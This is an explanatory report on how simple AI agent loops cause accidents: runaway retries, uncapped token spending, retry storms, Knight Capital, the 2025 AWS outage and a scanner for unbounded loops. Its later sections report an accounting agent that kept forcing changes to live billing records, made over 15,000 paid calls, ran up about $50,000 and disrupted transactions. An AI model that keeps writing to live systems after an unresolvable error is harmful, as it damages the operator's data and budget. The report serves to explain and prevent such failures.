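# Accidents from simple AI agent loops: runaway retries, uncapped spending and cascading errors

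## How an agent loop works and how it can fail to stop

An AI agent is a language model that a program calls repeatedly and that can act through tools, for example by running commands or querying a database. The program, called the scaffold, builds the model's input, carries out its tool calls and determines whether to call it again. Such agents have run up large bills, deleted data and disrupted services, with no attacker involved and no sign that the system had a stable aim of its own. The causes are usually ordinary, such as a request that kept failing or a spending limit that nobody had set, and how they lead to an accident depends on the loop that connects them.

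### The loop

Eight lines are enough to write one down.

```
record = [instructions, list of tools, user's request]
repeat:
    context = build_context(record)
    reply   = call_model(context)
    append reply to record
    if reply requests no tool: stop
    result  = run_tool(reply)
    append result to record
```

The context is the text the model receives at each call. It usually includes the whole record of earlier steps, because the model keeps no memory between calls. A tool call is the model's request for an action. LlamaIndex's *2. Agent Loop*, a page for developers learning to build agents, gives nearly the same program and wraps it in `while (true)`, the usual way to make code repeat forever.

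*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes a harmless run of Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. A user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The scaffold adds this request to the end of its standing material, which includes the tool list, a note on which folders the agent may write to and the name of the current folder, and sends everything to the model. The model replies with a tool call, in this case a shell command that prints the README. The scaffold runs the command, appends the file's text to the record and sends the longer record to the model. More tool calls may follow. The loop ends when the model replies without a tool call, with an ordinary message that it has added the diagram, and the user can type again. If the user then complains that something is missing from the diagram, the loop restarts with the entire earlier exchange in the context.

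Bolin calls everything between the user's message and the final reply a turn. One turn can include hundreds of steps, where each step is one pass through the loop.

### What brings it to an end

In the README run, the model's output ended the loop. The loop normally ends this way, which works well as long as the model eventually stops requesting tools, but nothing in the eight lines guarantees that it will.

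The result of a tool often matters as much. Many scaffolds call the model again when a test fails, when a server returns an error or when the program cannot parse the model's answer. The loop then continues until the failed step succeeds. For *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) scanned thousands of agent projects for loops of this kind and sorted them by what controls whether they continue: the model, a tool, some external state, an exception (the signal that a program raises when an operation fails), a deterministic rule, or a mixture. Their analysis does not count an exit that depends on the model's output as a bound, because the model may never produce the output that ends the loop.

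A fixed limit on the number of steps forces the loop to stop. Most toolkits for building agents offer one, under names such as maximum turns or recursion limit. One such toolkit, AI SDK, has a default limit of 20 steps, according to the December 2025 version of its manual page *Loop Control*. A developer can remove the limit with a single setting, but the manual now includes a warning that the agent could then "run indefinitely or incur significant costs".

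An agent loop that has a limit can still run forever, so Hou and colleagues ask whether the limit covers the whole feedback path, meaning the route by which the result of one step causes another step of the same kind. Suppose one agent drafts a report and a second agent checks it and sends it back for changes. The drafting agent may take at most 20 steps per draft, but if no rule caps the number of drafts, the pair can continue forever without breaking the 20-step limit. An effective limit is a stopping rule that the program enforces on the entire repeated path, whatever the model outputs. Developers fall short of this standard when they leave the limit out, switch it off, set it too high to matter or attach it to the wrong part of the path.

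A person or another program can also stop the loop from outside. Strands Agents' *Agent Loop*, the manual page of another toolkit, describes a cancel signal that takes effect only while the model's reply is arriving or just before a tool runs. A signal that arrives halfway through a long command therefore can't interrupt that command. This method also depends on a person or a timer to send the signal.

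A thin scaffold does little more than repeat the call, with few checks, limits or records of progress. The eight lines above are about as thin as a scaffold gets. They are adequate for adding a diagram to a README, but they test only whether the reply requests a tool, and the result is the same whether the 400th step was useful or useless. A runaway loop is one that keeps spending money or changing things after it has stopped making progress, and a thin scaffold has no way to distinguish it from a long job.

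### What repetition costs

Companies that sell access to models charge by the token, a unit of text roughly as long as a short word or part of one. Because the scaffold sends the record again at every step, the bill grows faster than the work. Let each step add k tokens to the record. The first step reads k tokens, the second reads 2k, and the n-th reads nk. The total is

k(1 + 2 + … + n) = k·n(n+1)/2.

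Doubling the number of steps therefore roughly quadruples the reading. (The instructions and tool list add a fixed amount per step, and the model's output costs extra; both are left out here.)

If an agent takes 500 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens to its record, the finished record holds one million tokens, but the model will have read about 250 million because it rereads the record at every step. At $1 per million tokens, that costs about $250. ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* reports a price close to this, 99 cents, for 5 September 2026. Prices vary considerably between models, and at $5 per million the same run would cost about $1,250. A loop left alone for 5,000 steps would in principle cost a hundred times as much as one of 500.

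Caching is one of two ways to reduce this figure. The provider saves its computation for the start of a context and reuses it when the next context begins with exactly the same text. *Prompt Caching in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) puts the saving at up to 90% of the cost of input. In the example, one million tokens are new and cost the full dollar, while the other 249 million or so are charged at a tenth of the full rate, which reduces the total from $250 to about $26. Bolin describes the computation as linear in the number of steps when the cache works, but the bill still grows quadratically if the provider charges anything for cached tokens. This is because the discount only reduces the charge by a constant factor. Changing the tool list in the middle of a run loses the discount, and an early version of Codex missed the cache because a bug made it list some tools in an inconsistent order.

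The other device is compaction. Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call. When the record passes a threshold, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. If the threshold were 200,000 tokens, a 500-step run would process at most 100 million input tokens, and more likely about half that, because the record shrinks after each compaction and then grows again. Once compaction begins, the cost rises in proportion to the number of steps. But compaction also removes an accidental safeguard, because a bare loop breaks down when its record no longer fits the window. With compaction, the loop can continue for as long as someone pays for it.

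### Tasks, goals and four kinds of failure

The word "goal" causes confusion here because it appears in the standard description of an agent. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, for example, adopts the definition "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". "Goal" there means the task somebody typed in. A coherent goal is something stronger, an aim that stays stable across situations and explains a system's choices, including how it gets round obstacles.

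Suppose an agent has sent the same failing query 400 times. This can be explained by an error message in the record, a model that tends to respond to errors by trying again, and a scaffold that runs whatever it receives. Suppose instead that the operator cuts off the agent's budget, the agent opens a second account, and when that account is closed, the agent copies its task to another machine. Opening an account and copying a task are different actions, and a single stable aim would explain both far better than the mechanics of the loop would.

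To call an accident one "without coherent goals" is to claim that an explanation like the one for the failing query is enough to account for it. The system still had a task, and in many cases the problem is that it kept carrying out that task. The claim is only about what is needed to explain the harm, not about what happens inside the model, so it can be tested case by case. Whether risk analysis centred on coherent goals has overlooked such harm is a separate dispute.

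The documented accidents show four kinds of failure, and most accidents combine more than one. The simplest is repeated retries, where an agent keeps trying a failed action although nothing has changed that could make it succeed. Another is uncapped spending, which can happen even when every step works as intended, if no part of the program tracks the total cost.

Some tool calls cause further damage outside the loop, as when a deletion also removes other data or a message prompts another agent to reply. A single step can be enough to cause this, so a cap on the number of steps offers little protection. But errors that lead to more errors within the loop need a long run. A wrong figure enters the record at an early step, and the model treats it as fact at every later step and bases each new action on it. A spending cap would eventually stop such a run, but it would not correct the figure.

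### How long and how widely agents run unattended

Codex alone had more than 5 million weekly users in June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). By October, Codex and ChatGPT for Work together had more than 40 million, according to *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026), in which the Chinese outlet 机器之心 retells a report by the American publication Every. The second figure includes another product, so the two can't be used to calculate a growth rate. Agents were still far from universal among OpenAI's customers. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of OpenAI's usage data, found that 17.3% of active users on business plans had used Codex in the 28 days before mid-June, and fewer than 1% of those on personal plans.

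Most runs are short. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports a median turn of about 45 seconds in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The longest turns matter most for accidents, and the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, before falling somewhat. Anthropic's later study of about 400,000 sessions, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), found that each prompt led to around ten actions on average and sometimes more than a hundred.

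People are also giving agents larger jobs. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that by May 2026, about a quarter of sampled individual Codex users had made at least one request that a model estimated, from reading the transcripts, would take a person more than eight hours.

Codex use is heaviest inside OpenAI, where staff have no limit on how much they use. On 11 June 2026 the median employee had Codex working for 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile ran about 71 hours of agent work in a day. The total can exceed 24 hours because Johnston and colleagues add up the time of agents running in parallel. Outside users' totals were much lower, and roughly two thirds of them never ran two agents at once.

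By mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) values the median researcher's use at more than $600 a day at list prices and the 90th percentile's at more than $7,000. Emberson estimates in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that this use has recently doubled about every month. The $250 loop worked out above would not stand out on anyone's bill there. Most firms have to watch their spending more closely, and heavy use can exhaust a budget even without a runaway loop. ITPro reports that Uber spent its annual AI budget in four months after encouraging staff to use as many tokens as they could, and only then introduced caps.

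It is harder to establish how closely people watch their agents. Claude Code by default asks the user to approve each action. New users switch to full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they are still paying some attention. Of the interruptions that Anthropic sampled, 17% happened because the agent was "slow, hanging, or excessive", which suggests that people at the screen stop a fair number of loops before they become reported incidents.

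Across the other software that customers build on Anthropic's models, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human involved in some way, and only 0.8% looked irreversible. These figures are rough because Claude classified each tool call on its own, without seeing the rest of the system. Humans appeared to be involved in 67% of tool calls on the most complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest.

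The running times for Codex and Claude Code cover only interactive use, so they leave out scheduled jobs that start an agent with nobody watching. Johnston and colleagues exclude turns run as part of a batch script. Anthropic's later study excludes non-interactive use, though it acknowledges that such use makes up a substantial share of activity.

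## The same failures in ordinary software: Knight Capital and retry storms

Brokers and cloud companies ran automated loops unattended long before anyone put a language model in one. Some of those loops caused expensive failures. Engineers could read the code afterwards and see why it had kept going, so nobody explained the failures by the software's aims. The two patterns that matter most for agents are a loop losing its stopping rule and many programs repeating failed requests until the repeats themselves cause more failures.

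### Knight Capital

Knight Capital Americas was a US stockbroker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because of a fault in one program. The main record is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the case brought against the firm by the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested them, but they come from the regulator's investigation rather than the firm's own account.

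The program was an order router called SMARS. It took in a customer's "parent" order and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges until the parent order was filled. An old function in the router, Power Peg, kept its own count of the shares traded as the exchanges filled the child orders, and stopped when the parent order was complete.

Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the share count earlier in the router's sequence of steps and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. The move removed Power Peg's effective limit, but this did no harm for the next seven years because nothing started the code.

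In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to open on 1 August. It wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on. The flag would start the new function on servers with the new code, but it would still start Power Peg on any server with the old code. Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, and a technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers. Nobody noticed, and Knight had no rule that a second person should check the installation.

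The first signs were emails that an internal system began sending at about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August. They named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and the recipients generally did not review them.

Once trading began, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth sent child orders continuously, regardless of how many shares the exchanges had already traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete, but that information never reached the router. In about 45 minutes, 212 parent orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. That is nearly 19,000 trades per parent order. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and had sold about $3.15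 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. In 37 stocks, its trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10%.

Knight had limits on order prices and positions, but neither stopped the orders. The price cap did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction, as these 212 were. The surplus trades collected in an account with a $2 million position limit, but nothing blocked new orders when the account exceeded it, and the unwanted positions came to more than 3,000 times that limit. Senior staff saw large positions building up at the open on a monitoring tool, but it sent no automatic alerts, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

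Knight's staff made the problem worse when they tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. The router was still trading, and flagged orders that reached those servers then started Power Peg there too. The SEC faulted Knight for having no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

Several simple measures could have prevented this accident. The SEC lists a second check of the installation, a monitoring procedure that covered the emails, and a retest of Power Peg in 2005. A control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it would have been more useful because it would also have caught unforeseen faults. In October 2011, one of Knight's desks had mistakenly traded on test data and lost nearly $7.5 million, but the firm fixed the problem at that desk without asking whether its other systems could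 send erroneous orders. Knight paid $12 million to settle the 2012 case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their market access.

### How retries multiply

Power Peg repeated an action that kept succeeding, but far more software repeats actions that fail. The Amazon Builders' Library's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* explains that failures in large systems are often partial or brief, so a second attempt often works. It also calls retries "selfish", because a client that retries takes more of the server's time to improve its own chances. This does little harm while failures are rare. When the server is failing because it is overloaded, however, each retry adds to the load and causes more failures. The result is a retry storm, an overload that clients sustain by repeating failed requests.

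Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of the company's book on running reliable services, has a worked example. A server can handle 10,000 requests a second and rejects the rest. Clients send 10,100, so 100 fail. One second later the clients repeat those 100 on top of 10,100 new requests. The server now receives 10,200, and 200 fail. If F(t) is the number of failures in second t, then

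F(t) = F(t − 1) + 100,

and failures keep growing although demand has not changed.

Google's code allows each request ten attempts, and it is easy to extend the example to see how much this cap helps. Suppose the server rejects requests at random and each attempt has a chance p of getting through. The load stops growing when only the surplus, 100 requests in every 10,100, fails all ten times:

(1 − p)¹⁰ = 100/10,100.

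This gives p ≈ 0.37 and a total load of 10,000/0.37, or about 27,000 requests a second. Demand only 1% above capacity has grown into a load 2.7 times what the server can handle, even with a cap on retries for each request.

The load grows much faster when several layers of software retry. In another of Google's examples, three layers (code in the browser, a frontend server and a backend server) stand between the user and an overloaded database. Each layer makes up to four attempts, the original and three retries. Every attempt by one layer can trigger four by the next, so one click can produce 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 attempts on the database. In general, n layers with a attempts each can produce aⁿ. Amazon's example has five layers with three tries each, which makes 243. These worst cases arise only when every attempt fails, but that can easily happen when a database is overloaded.

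Each layer in this example stays within the modest limit of four attempts that its programmer set, but no one set a limit for the whole path.

### Backoff, budgets and safe repeats

One standard way to restrain retries is exponential backoff, in which a client doubles its wait after each failure, from one second to two, four, eight and so on. A client that retries every second makes 60 retries in a minute, while one that doubles its wait makes five. The waits soon become very long, so programmers usually cap them, but then every client keeps retrying at the capped rate, so Amazon almost always limits the number of retries as well.

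Backoff does not help much if all the clients wait the same length of time. If a thousand clients lose their connection at the same moment and each waits one second, they will all return together. Jitter, a random addition to the wait, spreads them out. If each client picks a random delay of up to ten seconds, about a hundred return each second.

A retry budget caps retries across many requests. Google suggests 60 retries a minute for a server process, after which the process stops retrying failed requests. In a conference talk, Goh (2018) proposed limiting retries to a share of traffic, such as 10% of outgoing requests. Under that rule, retries can raise the load by a factor of at most 1/0.9, or about 1.11, however many requests fail. Three layers that all followed it would multiply the load by about 1.37 instead of 64. Amazon uses a similar device, a token bucket, in which each retry uses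 up a token and new tokens arrive at a fixed rate. The company built it into its standard programming library in 2016, and AWS's *Retry behavior*, the current manual page, lists a retry quota and backoff with jitter as part of the default setting.

A circuit breaker stops all calls to a service once errors pass a threshold. Amazon's guide warns that this makes a system switch abruptly between two modes, which is hard to test and may slow recovery. It recommends the token bucket instead, and retrying at only one layer for most operations that use few resources.

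These devices all reduce load, but a client still can't determine whether its first attempt worked. Suppose a shop's program asks a bank to charge a customer $50 and the reply never arrives. The request may have been lost on the way, or the bank may have made the charge but its reply was lost. In the second case, a retry charges the customer twice. A request is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. Setting an address to a given value is idempotent by nature, while charging $50 is not. Programmers can make the charge safe to repeat with an idempotency key, a unique label that the client attaches to the first request and every retry. If the bank has already received that key, it returns the earlier result instead of charging again. This works only if the client reuses the same key and the bank stores it until the client stops retrying.

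### Overload that outlasts its trigger

Google's server may stay overloaded even after demand falls to 9,000 requests a second, which it could handle comfortably without the accumulated retries. This can happen if rejecting a request takes work. Suppose a rejection takes a fifth of the effort of a proper answer, and retries have pushed the load to 20,000 requests a second. The server then spends a quarter of its capacity rejecting 12,500 requests a second and can answer only 7,500. Since 9,000 new requests arrive each second, the number of unanswered ones keeps rising.

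Bronson and colleagues (2021) named this pattern metastable failure in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems*. In their framework, a system is stable when its load is low enough for it to recover from any brief overload. It is vulnerable when it works well at a higher load but could not recover from a large enough overload. A trigger, such as a burst of traffic, pushes a vulnerable system into overload, and a feedback loop keeps it there after the trigger has gone. The engineer Marc Brooker (2021) welcomed the paper but thought it overstated its novelty, since researchers in control engineering and operations research had long known about such problems.

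Engineers run systems in the vulnerable state on purpose because it is cheaper. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. With a cache that stores recent answers and can handle 90% of requests, the service can handle 3,000 a second. If the cache fails, all 3,000 go to the database, ten times what it can handle. The cache can refill only from the database's answers, so if those arrive too late to be useful, the cache may stay empty long after the original fault is gone.

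To find out how common this is, Huang and colleagues read public incident reports, more than 600 according to the slides for a talk on the work (Huang, 2022). They found 21 metastable failures and added one from inside Twitter, for a total of 22 at 11 organisations. At least 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon's cloud business over a decade were metastable failures. Retries kept the overload going in more than half of the public cases. About 45% of the triggers were undetected bugs or engineers' errors, such as a faulty configuration, and load spikes featured in about 35% of incidents. Engineers had to shed load, for instance by refusing requests, in over 55% of cases. Outages most often lasted between 4 and 10 hours, and one at IBM lasted more than three days.

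These counts don't show how common such failures are, because companies tend to publish reports on severe incidents, many reports lack detail, and the researchers marked some of the 21 as only plausible. The evidence on how the failures happen is stronger, since the team also reproduced several types of metastable failure in test applications. Huang and colleagues argue that the root cause is usually the way a system optimised for normal conditions behaves under stress, rather than a particular bug or broken machine, and that this makes such failures hard to predict. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) proposes mathematical models and simulations that an engineer could use to estimate in advance when a service is vulnerable.

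### The AWS outage of October 2025

An outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, on 19 and 20 October 2025 involved a race between two automated processes and an overload that continued after the race ended. It had wide effects outside AWS; heise online's *AWS Outage* reports that it crippled the messaging service Signal for hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* gives a detailed account, which is the company's own version but is unusually specific about what its software did and when.

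DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find it through DNS, which translates a name into the numerical addresses of machines. DynamoDB has so many machines that AWS updated its DNS entries automatically. A program called the DNS Planner regularly wrote a new plan for where to send traffic. Three copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, independently applied the plans, so that updates would continue if one copy failed. Before starting to apply a plan, an Enactor checked once that the plan was newer than the last one applied.

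Shortly before 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October, one Enactor was running very slowly and had to retry its update on several entries. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied one of them to every entry and began to delete much older plans. Just then, the slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main entry for the Northern Virginia region and overwrote the new plan with its old one, because it was relying on an age check it had made at the start, which was now out of date. The second Enactor's clean-up then deleted the old plan, which had just become the live one. The deletion left the entry with no addresses and prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so people had to repair the system by hand.

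Engineers identified the DNS fault within 50 minutes and restored all the entries by 2:25 am. The outage continued for almost twelve more hours, until 2:20 pm, because the damage had spread beyond the original fault.

Much of the delay began in EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers. A management program there keeps a temporary lease on each physical machine and renews it by checking the machine every few minutes. These checks depend on DynamoDB, so leases gradually expired during the outage, and EC2 could not start new virtual servers on machines without one. When DynamoDB returned, the program tried to renew so many leases across the fleet that the attempts timed out before they could finish, and it put each failed attempt back in the queue. AWS, which calls this state "congestive collapse", had no established procedure for recovering from it. At 4:14 am engineers began to restrict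 incoming work and restart selected management machines, which emptied the queues, and by 5:28 am the program held leases on all the machines again.

This phase closely matches the definition of metastable failure, although AWS does not use the term. The trigger was gone at 2:25, but the retries kept the lease system overloaded, and it recovered only when engineers reduced the load. Some of the later delay came from an ordinary backlog. The system that sends network settings to new virtual servers had hours of work to catch up on and did not return to normal speed until 10:36 am.

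That backlog started another feedback loop. AWS's load balancers spread traffic across servers, and an automatic health check removes servers that do not respond. New servers were entering service before their network settings had arrived, so healthy servers sometimes failed the check. They were removed, then put back when they passed the next one. This repeated switching overloaded the health-check system and delayed its checks, which caused an automatic safety mechanism to take more working capacity out of service. At 9:36 am engineers turned this mechanism off, which brought the healthy servers back.

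AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactor worldwide until it could fix the race condition. Its other changes include a limit on how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail, a test of the lease system's recovery, and a throttle based on how much work is waiting. These measures don't depend on which fault starts the trouble, and neither does a comparison of orders entering and leaving Knight's router.

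### What changes when a model chooses the retry

Most of this applies directly to agents, which add more layers that can retry. The library that sends requests to a service may try each one three times, the scaffold may run a failed tool call three times, and the model may repeat the same call on ten successive steps. Together they can make 90 attempts. Backoff in the library doesn't delay the model's repeated calls, because each one reaches the library as a new request.

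Agents that share a model provider can also cause a retry storm. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in systems that use several model providers, includes a simulation in which 100 agents simultaneously turn to a provider that accepts 15 requests a minute. If each retried every second, they would send 6,000 requests a minute. The catalogue recommends backoff with jitter and a shared circuit breaker. *Cancellation Is Not Enough* (2026) studies metastable collapse inside the software that runs language models, and cites a practitioner's load test in which retries after an eight-second timeout raised the load by 35%.

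Retries also cost more for an agent than for an ordinary program. A conventional client can resend a request for almost nothing, while an agent usually makes another paid model call first. Backoff delays this spending but does not limit it.

Idempotency keys still work if whoever issues the retry reuses the key. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) tested this in *RetryBench*, using simulated software tasks in which a request had timed out. The original request might have failed, might still be running, or might have succeeded without the result being visible yet. A retry with the original key was safe in all three cases, but a retry with a different key did the work twice in two of them. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, chose the safe retry in all 40 trials of each version of the prompt. A third, GPT-5.6 Luna, did so in all 40 trials when the prompt showed only the right key, but in only 10 of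 40 when the prompt also contained an invalid key described as "Candidate recovery key". When the invalid key was described as "Alternative key string", Luna chose the safe retry in 39 of 40.

The four tasks were small, and the researchers chose wording to cause difficulty, so the results are weak evidence of how often such mistakes happen in practice. But the results do show that when a model has to pick the key, a safeguard that is automatic in ordinary software can depend on a phrase in the prompt. Liu and colleagues also cite a separate study, Li's *Limbo*, which found no duplicates among 432 repeated requests that kept their original key. The duplicates in that study came from requests with a missing or changed key.

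A scaffold can take this choice away from the model. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes a wrapper that checks after a timeout whether the action has already taken effect, and retries only if it hasn't. The wrapper computes the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and the approximate time. In 300 simulated runs, half with the wrapper and half without, it significantly reduced duplicate actions and left success rates about the same. The comparison favours the wrapper somewhat, because the prompt for the runs without it instructed the agent to retry without checking.

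Because the wrapper's key depends on the content, it changes if the model rewords an email before resending it. A server that relies on the key will then accept the second email as new, and only the check on the outcome can prevent a duplicate.

Ordinary clients rarely have this problem because they normally resend the same request. Models often vary their attempts, and some scaffolds make every retry different. In one project that Hou and colleagues examined, the scaffold responds to an empty or malformed answer by adding a corrective instruction to the record and calling the model again, so each request differs from the one before. The scaffold has no cap on these retries.

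This weakens the common defence of breaking a loop when the same combination of tool and arguments appears a set number of times, a rule described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Yang, Liu and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling*, counted such repeats in agents fixing software bugs. Across 30 tasks, an agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro made the same call twice in a row only three times, and each time it then moved on to a different call. An agent running on Qwen3-Coder-Plus never made the same call twice in a row. A detector that looked for similar stretches of activity raised 36 alerts on the DeepSeek runs and 19 on the Qwen runs.

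Many of those alerts may have been false, because editing a file and testing it again can look much like a loop but is also how people fix bugs. The researchers checked one of the tasks by hand and judged six of the eight alerts in the unassisted run to be justified.

Exact repeats are much more common in other work. Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, tested agents on questions answered from databases and documents. Step-by-step agents made at least one identical call on 0.4% to 45.5% of questions, depending on the model and the task. When the researchers made the search tool less reliable, the share for Gemini-3-Flash rose to 66.9% on the most affected task. A rule against identical calls would catch many of these cases, though sometimes late. In one run, the agent searched for whether the film director John Schlesinger was also a writer and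 producer, and the search failed. It tried "What were the occupations of director John Schlesinger?", then the same question without the word "director", then repeated that version. A rule that acts on the second identical call would have stopped the agent at this fourth search, but one that waits for a third would have let it continue.

Forbidding the variation would be a mistake, because it is often what makes an agent's retry worthwhile. Google advises ordinary clients never to retry a malformed request, since the same request will fail again, but an agent can read the error, correct the request and succeed. A limit on the total number of calls, or on their cost, works however the agent words its requests, but it applies equally to a fourth search that finds the answer and one that finds nothing useful.

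## An accounting agent and one corrupted value: retries with no limit

A financial firm's accounting agent made more than 15,000 paid calls to other software in under an hour while trying to correct one bad record. The calls cost about $50,000, and the agent disrupted live business transactions. Mandiant, Google's security firm, describes the case in *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report on what its staff and Google's threat analysts saw over the past year. Most of the report concerns attackers, but there was no attacker in this case.

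The public evidence is thin. Mandiant does not name the firm, so outsiders can't check the story, and Mandiant has some incentive to publicize alarming cases because it sells security services. Pogorelec's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) covered the report for the trade site Help Net Security. The details below follow Churchill's *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (2026), a commentary from a small company that runs its own agents. Churchill takes the facts from Mandiant and Help Net Security and says the commentary adds no new figures.

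### From a bad record to a $50,000 bill

The firm used the agent to reconcile anomalies in its ledger, which means finding entries that don't agree and working out why. The agent could read and change the firm's internal billing databases. It reached a record with a corrupted null value, null being the marker for a database field that has no value. Churchill does not explain the corruption, but an amount may have been empty or garbled where the next program expected a number. The agent called a tool to format the record, and the tool failed.

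Churchill then describes an "unconstrained recursive reasoning loop" in which the agent repeatedly tried to force a correction. The details of the loop have to be inferred from how agent loops normally run. The scaffold probably added the tool's error to the run's record and called the model again. With an unfinished task and an error in its context, the model requested another correction. The value was still corrupt, so that attempt failed too, and its error led to the next one. If the scaffold had any limit on attempts or cost, it was too high to matter or applied to something else. This explanation requires only the assigned task, a persistent error and a scaffold that kept calling the model.

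The reported figures suggest that the loop did more than retry one call at a time. More than 15,000 calls in under an hour is over four a second, while a loop that waits two seconds for each reply would make only 1,800 calls in an hour. Either many attempts ran at once, or each attempt set off several paid calls. Churchill writes of a "burst of paid calls" per attempt, which suggests the second explanation. The word "recursive" would fit the first, since a recursive procedure starts further copies of itself. If every failed attempt started two more, fourteen rounds would produce 16,383 calls, so a limit of twenty rounds would not have prevented them.

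The calls averaged about $3.30 each, which is high. At $5 per million tokens, a model would have to read about 670,000 tokens per call to cost that much. An agent with a large part of a ledger in its context might read that many, but the bill may also include charges for database queries or other cloud services. If it does, a cap on tokens alone would have missed part of the spending.

It is also unclear how the agent disrupted transactions. Churchill blames its permission to write to live systems and argues that an agent that could only propose corrections would have wasted money without changing the firm's data. That is plausible, since half-finished corrections to billing records could easily block a payment. But a flood of heavy queries can also slow a database for other users, and removing write access would not prevent that.

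Churchill's main criticism is that the agent "failed open", meaning that it carried on after an error it could not resolve, when it should have "failed closed" by stopping and passing the record to a person. Stopping at every error would be too strict, since agents can often correct a failed request. A cap on attempts per record would allow such corrections. Churchill imagines a cap that stops the agent at call 200, which would have limited the bill to about $670 at the average price per call. A spending alert would probably have come too late, since such alerts catch runaway agents "at invoice time" (InfoQ, 2026).

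### What makes a loop "infinite"

Churchill says almost every expensive agent failure follows this pattern, but offers only this one case. Hou and colleagues provide better evidence that the underlying defect is widespread, having searched public code for it. They call it an infinite agentic loop and define it by three conditions: the program contains a feedback path that runs through a model, a tool or another agent; each pass along the path uses resources or makes the stored record grow; and no effective limit covers the path.

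"Infinite" describes what the code allows, so a program can have this defect and never run away. Knight Capital's Power Peg function lacked its share count for seven years before anything started it. Similarly, an agent with no retry limit can work well until it reaches a record it can't fix.

Under the strictest part of the definition, an exit does not count as a limit if it depends on the model's output. One of the study's examples is code in the open-source project Bisheng that connects agents to Moonshot's models. The code calls the model and reads a status field in the reply. If the status is "tool_calls" and the model has requested a web search, the code adds the request and a result to the record and calls the model again. When the model gives an ordinary answer, the status changes and the loop ends. The code's `break` command exits only an inner loop that goes through the tool requests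 in a single reply. The outer loop has no maximum number of calls and no time limit.

By this standard even the eight-line agent loop shown earlier is defective, so Hou and colleagues' count includes some loops that may never cause trouble. The rule still makes sense, because an exit that depends on the model is least reliable when something has gone wrong and the model keeps responding to the same error. The accounting agent presumably had such an exit, since its model could have stopped requesting corrections at any time, but it still made 15,000 calls.

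Hou and colleagues consider attackers as well as accidents. They assume that an outsider can't change the agent's code but can send it prompts, documents or web addresses that keep it looping. The accounting case shows that bad data in a firm's own database can have the same effect.

### How the scanner finds a missing limit

The team's scanner, IAL-Scan, reads a project's code without running it. It first translates the code into a list of facts in a common format: where the program calls a model or a tool, what determines whether a loop continues, what adds text to the record, and where the developer has set a limit.

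The common format is necessary because many agent loops don't look like loops in the code. In the toolkit LangGraph, a developer builds an agent as a graph of steps, connected by separate commands. One command might lead from the model step to the tool step and another back again. Together they form a loop, though neither contains a word such as `while` or `repeat`. When the researchers switched off the scanner's support for particular toolkits, its alerts rose from 74 to 276, while confirmed failures among them fell from 68 to 61.

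The scanner then joins the facts into its own graph, with an arrow from one action to another wherever the first can lead to the second. A feedback path appears as a cycle. For the accounting agent, as reconstructed above, the cycle would run from the model call to the formatting tool, then to the error, and back to the model call. To find cycles, the scanner looks for strongly connected components, which are groups of actions where each can be reached from every other by following the arrows. It also includes any single action with an arrow back to itself. It ignores exits and limits at this stage because the first step is to find everything that can repeat, whether or not the repetition eventually stops.

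Many cycles are harmless, such as those in a program that reads search results page by page or a parser working through a file. The scanner filters these out, along with cycles that an agent's normal starting points can't reach. For each one left, it identifies what makes the cycle continue or stop and checks whether a limit applies to the whole repeated path.

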